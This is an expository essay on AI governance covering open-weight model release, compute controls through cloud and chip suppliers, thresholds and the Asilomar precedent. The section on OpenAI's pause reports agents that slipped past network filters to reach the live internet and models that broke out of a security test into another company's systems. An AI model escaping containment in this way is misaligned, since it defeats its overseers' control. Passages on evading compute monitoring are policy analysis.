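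Building such a model took about as long as forecast, but releasing one took longer. DeepMind had Gopher ready in that time but didn't announce it for another year and never released it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, opened an API for a model of GPT-3's size in August 2021. Meta was the first to offer the weights of a model that size, with OPT-175B in May 2022, but it gave the full-size version only to researchers who applied. OpenAI's restraint lasted as long as it did partly because the next few developers were also restrained and partly because training was expensive.

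### Where refused users go

A user whom one developer turns away can try a rival with looser rules, download an open-weight model, or buy access through a reseller's account. They could also train a new model, but that costs so much more that few people with bad intentions would consider it. In an earlier forecast for the years to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was almost certain that all but the most capable states would focus on using or adapting models that others had built.

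People can avoid refusals by downloading an open-weight model that its developer has not trained to refuse. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that it helped with writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and with offensive operations, and that its safeguards blocked neither. It was much less skilled than the leading American models, trailing them by a wide margin on a test built from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anyone refused by the American companies that summer could still get help from Kimi K3, but of lower quality.

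Some of a model's skill can also leak through the API. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, so a rival can collect training material by asking many questions. The US government accused Moonshot of covertly copying an Anthropic model this way to develop Kimi K3, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). The accusation may be wrong, but if it is right, Moonshot copied some of the model's skill even though Anthropic had kept the weights.

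Criminals are already using two of these routes. The NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security teams designed to test their own defences, in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that such attacks have become cheap because the frameworks are widely available and attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

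This is good evidence that attackers get round developers' controls in practice, but weaker evidence about how much harm results. The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on open models and how many on resold access. The difference matters because a developer that discovers a reseller can close the account, whereas nobody can withdraw an open model. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that the frameworks were noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Some of these attackers would presumably have succeeded without AI, though more slowly.

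### The chance that somebody releases

Suppose that *n* developers could each release a model with some dangerous ability, that each decides independently, and that each has a probability *p* of going ahead. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one releases is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses p = 0.1. Its last column gives the chance that remains if one developer keeps a promise to hold back.

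| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one does | Chance if one is certain not to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 86% |

A perfectly kept promise removes the whole risk when there is one developer and hardly any of it when there are twenty.

The idea behind the calculation comes from Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details are soon widely known.

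Scientists can publish harmful work without being greedy or reckless. Each scientist estimates the good and harm that publication would do, each estimate contains some error, and the person who acts is likely to be the one whose error is most optimistic. The larger the group, the larger that error tends to be. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that someone in this position should give weight to the others' disagreement, and perhaps defer to them or accept a vote. An AI developer could follow that advice only if it knew what other developers thought, which is one reason for them to talk to each other.

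Real developers also differ in how cautious they are. If four each have a 2% chance of releasing and a fifth has a 90% chance, the chance that at least one releases is about 91%. If the four cautious developers were certain never to release, it would still be 90%. In this case, persuading the fifth would remove most of the risk, which a norm kept only by the cautious developers would barely change.

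The assumption of independence is wrong too, because developers watch one another. If they all relied on the same safety assessment and always made the same decision, the chance of a release would stay at 10% however many there were. Anything that moves them towards this, such as a shared test or a respected leader's example, makes the formula overestimate the risk. Competition has the opposite effect, because a developer that expects a rival to release within weeks has less reason to wait, so *p* probably rises as *n* does. Copying after the first release doesn't change the chance of a first release, but it spreads the dangerous ability faster and makes it pointless for the first developer to withdraw its model. Nobody has measured *p*, so the percentages are useful mainly for showing how quickly the risk grows with the number of developers.

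The right value of *n* also depends on the ability in question. It might be twenty for an ability that any very large model has, but between three and ten for one that only models near the frontier have. When only one company has a new ability, *n* is 1, and that company's decision determines the outcome for a while.

Adding time to the calculation makes this clearer. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of releasing in any given month. With five developers, the average wait for the first release is about 2.4 months, and if one drops out it rises to 2.9, about two weeks longer. With two developers, the average wait is a little over five months, and if one drops out it rises to ten, so restraint by one of two leaders can delay the first release by several months.

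### A partial cut in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 is unusual because the company measured the effect of its restraint. During development, the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained with both included.

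Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
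|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by fewer than ten points, about a sixth. Maier notes that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone will be able to download. People who download it can also train it on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

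The DeepSeek score shows how a rival can undo part of the effect of one developer's restraint. If Moonshot had made no cuts, the best open-weight model for this kind of hacking would have solved 90.5% of the tasks. Because Moonshot did make them, the best available was DeepSeek's, at 85.7%. Moonshot lowered its own model's score by 9.5 points but the best available score by only 4.8. A deeper cut to K3.1 Pro would not have lowered the best available score any further.

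Moonshot's reasons also bear on whether developers decide independently. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that, according to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company was therefore basing its limit on what the leading closed developers had already released. If they had held their models back, the same rule would have required Moonshot to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability further or delay its release. This is the best recent evidence that leaders set expectations for the developers behind them, even across the rivalry between the United States and China. The drawback is that the limit rises whenever a leader releases a model that is better at hacking.

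It is hard to say how voluntary the decision was. AsiaOne reports that a week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware and restrictions on some tools that look for flaws. Moonshot must have filtered its training data before then, so the published draft can't have prompted the filtering, though the company may have known the proposal was coming.

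### What a few months are worth

If a dangerous ability will spread anyway, delaying it is useful only if somebody uses the time well. In cybersecurity, defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Such a model finds flaws for whoever runs it, so careful companies that have it first can let software makers use it early. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this a "defender's window" and expects it to be brief. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, since it sells the models that defenders would use, but officials have described something similar. The NCSC's operations director, quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, said that the British government was finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

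The order of events in 2026 fits the idea of a window. After the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued a warning in June, software makers released patches at record rates, and by late September attacks had not risen comparably, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). The developers of the Linux kernel alone patched more than a thousand flaws in October, according to his article *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks after that article, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks since September.

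Defenders therefore seem to have had a head start of a few months, although attackers might have been slow to adopt the new tools even if every model had been open from the first day. How much this head start helps depends on how fast models improve. According to Expert Insights, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber operation the best models can reliably carry out alone was doubling about every five months. At that rate, an attacker whose model is six months behind the newest can automate operations a little under half as long as those a defender with the newest model can automate.

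After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the patch, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. The attacks on Firefox that GLM-5.3 produced worked in the period between a flaw's discovery and the installation of its patch. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks would probably grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. If he is right, a few months' delay helps well-run organisations considerably but does very little for neglected systems.

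The time gained by one developer's restraint may be less useful against dangers other than software flaws. A software maker can patch a flaw in days, but nothing works as quickly to protect a population from a new disease or mass-produced propaganda.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the most expensive act of restraint of 2026. From 20 September to 1 October, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. During a training exercise on 20 September, an AI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused the others and any use of the models with tools until it had checked the repair to the filters and tested the system further (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation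 of top AI models*, 2026).

The pause was OpenAI's second in about a month, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). Before the first, OpenAI models had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI improved its containment afterwards, but not enough.

The formula for releases does not apply to this kind of accident. The danger came from OpenAI's own models on OpenAI's own machines, so OpenAI could remove it for eleven days by stopping work, whatever anyone else was doing. One developer's restraint is most effective against accidents like this, though it does not protect against a similar accident at another company.

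No other company is known to have joined OpenAI's August pause. Anthropic said at the time that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make a pause necessary, and Axios noted that neither company was stopping altogether. OpenAI has since described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It now wants its rivals to accept common safety thresholds.

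A company about three months ahead of the best open-weight models can pause for eleven days and still be ahead of them. But Anthropic and Google release new models every few weeks, so a three-month pause would probably have put OpenAI well behind both.

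## Can cloud providers and chip suppliers be made the point of control?

OpenAI paused its own training in September, but the owner of a rented data centre could force a pause on an unwilling developer. No government can watch everyone who might train a powerful model, but it might be able to watch the few companies that rent out the machines and the even fewer that make the chips. Renting would then make powerful models easier rather than harder to govern, because every customer would depend on a supplier who could cut off access.

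### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the fullest case for this reply. They compare computing power with data, algorithms and skilled people, which developers also need. Computing power stands out because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is highly concentrated.

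A data centre that can train a frontier model is hard to hide because it holds thousands of chips and uses a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres in the size class used for GPT-4 existed in 2023.

Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip decides who may use it and can disconnect it. In contrast, people can copy a published algorithm without limit, and the US government failed when it tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Computing power is also easy to measure. An inspector can count chips and multiply by their rated speed, but nobody can measure the skill of a research team that way.

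The supply chain has the fewest companies at its start. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC did about 90% of the contract manufacturing of advanced chips, and Samsung did the rest. Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics chips in data centres. Its share may well have fallen since, because Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, but TSMC manufactures those too.

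Ownership of data centres is less concentrated, though still narrow. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) names nine leading hyperscalers: six American (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and three Chinese (Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent). Most new AI computing power has gone to the United States, so the US government can regulate most of it through companies under its own law. Only the Chinese government has the same power over the Chinese providers, so a worldwide scheme would need both governments.

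### What a cloud provider could do

Heim and colleagues want governments to use compute providers much as they use banks. Laws against money laundering require banks to check who their customers are, keep records, and act to stop illicit transfers. Far fewer companies could host frontier training than run a bank, so they should be easier to supervise. The proposal covers only customers who use enough computing power to develop or run frontier AI, and it gives providers four jobs: security, record keeping, verification and enforcement.

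Securing means protecting the customer's model from theft. The provider guards the building, updates the basic software on the machines and keeps customers' systems apart. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They want stricter standards for machines that can train frontier models, because a thief who copies a model escapes every control the developer placed on it.

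To bill accurately, providers already record who pays, which machines each customer used and for how long. With those records, a government could see who was using computing power on a large scale, and investigators could trace a harmful model back to the people who trained it. This would need almost no new technology. Heim and colleagues suggest protecting customers' secrets by having providers keep the detailed records themselves and hand them over only when the law requires it.

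Verifying takes more effort because the provider has to check what customers tell it. The provider would first check a customer's identity. A sanctioned company can hide behind another firm, so the largest customers might face the enhanced checks that banks use for risky clients, which can include an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the business. The provider would then ask what the customer planned to do and compare the answer with the machines' activity. If a customer claimed to be training several small models, the machines should not all be working on one large job.

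A cloud provider can enforce a rule by slowing a job, refusing to start it or closing the account. It could, for example, withhold a large cluster until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Providers already close accounts, which is easy, but blocking a specific model is much harder because they usually do not know which models their customers are running.

### What a provider can see

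Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and read the privacy policies of several to find out what information the providers collect. The table simplifies the results.

| Information | What it shows | Can the customer hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often, by giving false details |
| Machines rented and hours used | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
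| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Roughly how much computation the job took | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and the model itself | What the customer is training, and on what | Yes, since providers don't normally look |

Billing records alone set an upper limit on the size of a training run:

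available compute = number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds rented

A customer would need about 32,000 Nvidia H100s running for 90 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, at the rate assumed earlier of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost nearly $1 billion. Hardly any customers rent on that scale, so a provider looking for frontier training can ignore almost all of its customers.

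Cloud providers have a harder time telling what a large customer is doing with the machines. A big training run keeps its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, moves data between them in regular patterns and exchanges little with the internet. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise jobs from signs like these, and one was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten designs an AI job used. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to recognise.

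Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time would raise mostly false alarms if frontier training runs are rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are frontier training runs. The classifier would catch nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 50 of the other 990, so someone would have to follow up about 60 cases. This is manageable if the follow-up is a phone call, but not if every flag goes straight to a regulator. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to combine automatic classification with customers' own declarations and to investigate doubtful cases.

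Cloud providers still can't see the most important facts about a model. A provider might establish that a customer had used 10^26 operations to train a model, but not whether the training data included virus genomes or whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. To find out, the provider would have to read the customer's code and data, which its contracts forbid in most circumstances and few customers would accept.

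*Confidential computing* might get round this. Some modern chips, including the H100, have a sealed area that keeps code and data secret even from the owner of the machine. The chip can also issue a signed statement about what ran inside. A developer could use this statement to prove, without revealing the model, that it had run a required safety test. Encryption would then help oversight if a rule obliged developers to supply the proof, but otherwise it would only hide more from the provider. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated these methods in commercial use.

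Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on computing power could threaten privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power in the hands of whoever decides who may compute. They would exempt small-scale computing and reserve the controls for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm has occurred. They would also regularly review which technology the controls cover.

### What governments have done

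The United States has gone furthest in controlling computing power, but mostly to slow China down rather than to make AI safe. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed the US rule that came closest to Heim and colleagues' scheme. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control agency, compared this to the know-your-customer checks in other industries. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to the National Law Review. The proposal did not cover American customers, who could just as easily train a dangerous model.

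The proposal seems to have stalled. It rested partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and partly on an order Trump signed in 2021. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a copy from March 2025. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, suggests that little changed afterwards. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Congress would have little reason to permit voluntary reports if the department had already made them compulsory.

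Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but for most of that time a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held for nearly twenty years that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version, but the bill needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law.

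That same month, BIS set out conditions for selling some advanced chips to China after all. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American users, according to the Federal Register (2026). The buyer must also run know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The plan to require such checks of American cloud companies has apparently made no progress.

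In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to its office in another country. That requirement dates from November 2023, but it left Chinese companies free to rent chips that others had bought. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of selling Chinese companies this kind of access.

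BIS dealt with renting in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule was meant to stop companies from evading the controls through data centres "in third countries". Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule does not regulate renting itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received its chips. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

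"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the rate assumed earlier, that many chips could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about 110 days. The rule would therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips in one place for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but not from training a trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2.5, which needs less compute.

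The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This favours American hyperscalers over local rivals and probably concentrates the market further.

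The United States has withdrawn most of its rules based on training-compute thresholds. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report very large clusters, until Trump revoked it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required export licences for closed models above the same threshold, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

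The EU's AI Act kept its lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it. California adopted 10^26 in a frontier-model law that its governor signed in September 2025. Both laws place these duties on the developer, and neither requires cloud providers to check whether developers report truthfully, which is the role Heim and colleagues had in mind for them.

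The American export rules show that a government can use chip suppliers to control what happens in data centres abroad. But the restrictions depend on a customer's nationality rather than on how carefully it develops AI, so a reckless American developer can rent 100,000 chips at home without a licence. Even a careful Chinese developer cannot easily rent 1,000 in Malaysia. The American government could add safety conditions to the same licences, but other countries might suspect that safety was an excuse to protect American companies.

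### Splitting the work and renting abroad

A developer could try to stay below a reporting threshold by training for a month with one provider, then copying the half-finished model to another and continuing there, much as bank customers break up a large deposit to avoid an automatic report. Heim and colleagues propose watching the rate of computation as well as the total. To complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with three providers in turn, a customer still needs about 32,000 chips at each one, a number each provider will notice. If providers also report in a standard format, a regulator can add up the computation across them. Splitting therefore weakens the approach but doesn't defeat it, at least while the training happens in one place at a time.

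Renting abroad is a more serious problem, because a provider in another country may have no duty to check or report anything. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. Until they do, chip controls partly fill the gap, because a data centre in Malaysia that wants more Nvidia chips has a reason to obey American rules. But enforcement is uncertain. The November rule applies only if the exporter knows how the data centre will use the chips, and a customer can hide behind a local company. Stan notes that US officials are prepared to punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

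Export controls leave an odd gap inside the United States. The Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres under both Biden and Trump, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. The controls mainly cover goods that leave the country, and a chip in a Texas data centre doesn't leave when someone in Shanghai uses it.

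This gap defeats much of the purpose of the controls if they are meant to deny China computing power. But if the aim is to keep watch over powerful models, a Chinese developer who rents in Texas is easier to supervise than one who builds a data centre in China, because the American provider can see how much computation the developer does and can stop it. Heim and colleagues describe supervision through the cloud as more precise and flexible than a ban on chip exports. A government has to choose between the two aims to some extent, because it loses sight of customers it forces out of the cloud.

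### Developers with their own machines

Developers such as Google and Meta, which train models in their own data centres, have no outside supplier of computing power to check on them or cut them off. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply inside such companies, so that the part that runs the data centres would keep records on the part that trains the models. A company could keep these records, but it would be much less likely to report itself or shut down its own most valuable project.

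Some of the strongest models come from companies that own their machines, so no independent cloud provider can act as a check on them. This is a major gap in the scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented computing power, but from their own investors, who would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to stop a training run.

Companies that own their data centres have no cloud provider to serve as a convenient intermediary, but a government can still inspect them directly. Large data centres are easy to find and few enough for a regulator to visit. Biden's order moved towards this by requiring anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to report its existence and location. That threshold is roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed, three times as many as a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Heim and colleagues noted that it would miss some clusters that could train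 frontier models. A lower threshold would have solved that problem.

Developers who make their own chips are harder to control through suppliers. In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. The training took slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Sastry and colleagues had warned that controls would encourage countries to build separate supply chains. China still has far less computing power than the United States, so for now the American controls slow Chinese developers down. If Chinese factories catch up, those controls will stop working in China, and only the Chinese government will be able to supervise computing there.

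### Do thresholds pick out the dangerous models?

All these schemes need a way to decide which training runs deserve attention, and most use training compute. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that this is a mistake because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for any fixed number to be useful. No policy had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

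Her main evidence is that small models increasingly outperform large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which had more than twenty times as many parameters. Parameter counts alone can mislead, but Llama-3 8B also took less computation to train. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the formula for training compute, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about a fifth of the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon 180B.

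More recent models strengthen her case. Llama 3.1-405B is well above the EU's threshold, while Kimi K2.5, released a year and a half later and almost certainly more capable, is well below it. Hooker attributes such gains largely to better data and training methods. As these improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

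A fixed threshold also captures more models every year. No deployed model had reached 10^26 FLOP when Hooker wrote, but Epoch AI forecasts that hundreds will by 2030. That threshold may have been too high to matter in 2024, but it could cover too many models to be practical by 2030.

Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, combined with an index of several performance measures. The index is a good idea. The moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it could leave dangerous models unsupervised. If a model was dangerous enough to supervise in 2026, an equally capable one in 2028 may be just as dangerous, yet it could fall outside the top few per cent.

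Supporters of thresholds can reply that training compute works as a first filter, because a regulator can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Heim and colleagues call for constantly revising the threshold and for considering other signs of risk, such as the kind of training data. EU law already allows the Commission to include models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if they are capable enough. Hooker's criticism therefore defeats the case for using compute to measure danger, but only weakens the case for using it to decide where to look first. A compute filter will still miss small specialised models, for example in biology, which Sastry and colleagues agree need other kinds of regulation.

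Thresholds based on training compute can also miss gains made after initial training. DeepSeek put the computing cost of its V3 base model at about $5.6 million. In 2025 it reported that the further training that produced R1, a model much better at mathematics and programming, had cost only about $294,000. A threshold that counted only initial training would treat the two models as equally risky. Hooker adds that people can improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which does not count as training.

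California's law partly deals with this by adding later training to the total, including any that a developer does on an existing model. At the frontier, later training has also become large enough to notice. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for initial training. The gains from later training weaken thresholds most for developers who start from somebody else's open-weight model, since they can improve it greatly for a sum that no cloud provider would find unusual.

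### Training across many sites

In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large model required all the chips to be in one place. The chips in an ordinary training run exchange results at every step, and links between distant sites are too slow for these exchanges. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several of its data centres, but it had very fast private connections between them.

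Newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, and then the sites combine their changes and start again from the result. Researchers at Google DeepMind published one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. With eight groups of chips, it performed as well as ordinary training while communicating about 500 times less. In January 2025 they published a version that spread each exchange over time, so the chips did not have to wait for it.

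In late 2024, the American start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of what Kimi K2.5 took. In May 2025, the company again used scattered machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, though Alibaba had done the initial training.

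A developer who scaled this up could avoid any rule that applies only to big clusters. It would need about 42 data centres, each with 760 H100s, to complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days without exceeding the November rule's threshold at any one site. The rule addresses this by counting "linked data centers" as one if they share work as a unified whole, but it is less clear how BIS would discover that 42 sites with different owners were working together. The providers could notice the traffic, since every site training a trillion-parameter model would have to send and receive about a terabyte at each exchange. Compression would shrink the traffic, and encryption would hide its contents but not its size.

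Training across many sites is therefore a growing threat to detection, though the published examples from smaller organisations are far from the frontier. Spreading out the training does not make chips easier to obtain. Somebody still has to buy or rent 32,000 of them, and almost all come from the same few manufacturers. A registry of chip sales, one of the measures that Sastry and colleagues discuss, would be more useful here than inspecting large sites, but far more intrusive, because it would have to track fairly small purchases.

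### Models that anyone can download

Once a model's weights are released, cloud providers and chip suppliers can't control who uses it. A single server with eight H100s can run a trillion-parameter model, yet it has only about 1% of the computing power at which the November rule begins to apply. Someone who owns such a server doesn't need a cloud provider. A provider that rents one out sees a small customer with an ordinary server and can't tell whether the customer is running Kimi K2.5 or something harmless.

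Sastry and colleagues accept this and conclude that governments must act during development, before anyone can copy the model. For example, a licence for a large training run could require tests before the developer publishes the weights. But the developers of most of the largest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government would have to impose that condition on them. The US government has never tried to impose one on American developers. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest controls it has issued, covered only closed weights.

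Suppliers keep some influence over people who use a downloaded model on a large scale. Running thousands of copies at once, for a huge propaganda campaign or a wave of cyberattacks, takes thousands of chips, and a provider can notice that and ask questions. But the attacks on Firefox that GLM-5.3 produced cost far too little to stand out in a cloud company's accounts.

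## What did the 1975 Asilomar conference achieve?

Controls on cloud companies and chip makers hardly reach people who run a downloaded model, so a lot depends on how careful developers are before they release one. Supporters of an Asilomar for AI think scientists can write their own rules for this, because biologists did so in the 1970s. Biologists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974, and the precautions they agreed on at Asilomar in February 1975 became the basis of official rules in the United States. But a government agency and several towns had to make those rules binding, and the danger turned out to be much smaller than the biologists had feared.

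### The fear

Bacteria carry some of their genes on small rings of DNA called *plasmids*. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut plasmids open with enzymes and insert genes from other species. Some of these enzymes leave short loose ends that stick to any other DNA the same enzyme has cut. Once the plasmid is back inside a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign gene every time it divides. This gave biologists many copies of any gene they wanted to study, and they hoped that bacteria would one day make drugs such as insulin.

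Researchers usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists worried that a modified strain might infect a laboratory worker, spread outside, and pass on genes for antibiotic resistance, a toxin or cancer. Laboratory habits did not reassure them. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes researchers who sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Many had come from chemistry or genetics and had little training in handling dangerous microbes.

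The first objection came in 1971, after Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to protest, and Berg postponed the experiment that autumn.

Berg's decision to give up his tumour virus experiment did not bind other scientists. By early 1974, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment, and Berg said he was "really shocked". OpenAI had much the same experience with GPT-2. Berg responded by asking everyone to stop.

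### The pause

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published their request as an open letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July. There were eleven signatories, among them Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins
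- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or similar carriers.

They asked colleagues to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee that would study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

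The pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine, and no open breach seems to have come to light. It was fairly easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work, most other experiments remained open to them, and the signatories had promised a meeting within months to decide what to do next.

It is still too strong to say that scientists universally observed the pause. Cobb's *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* notes that, before Asilomar, the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme, FERMENT, to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. The pause held among scientists whose colleagues could see their work, but Western scientists had no way of knowing whether Soviet military laboratories were doing the experiments that everyone else had deferred.

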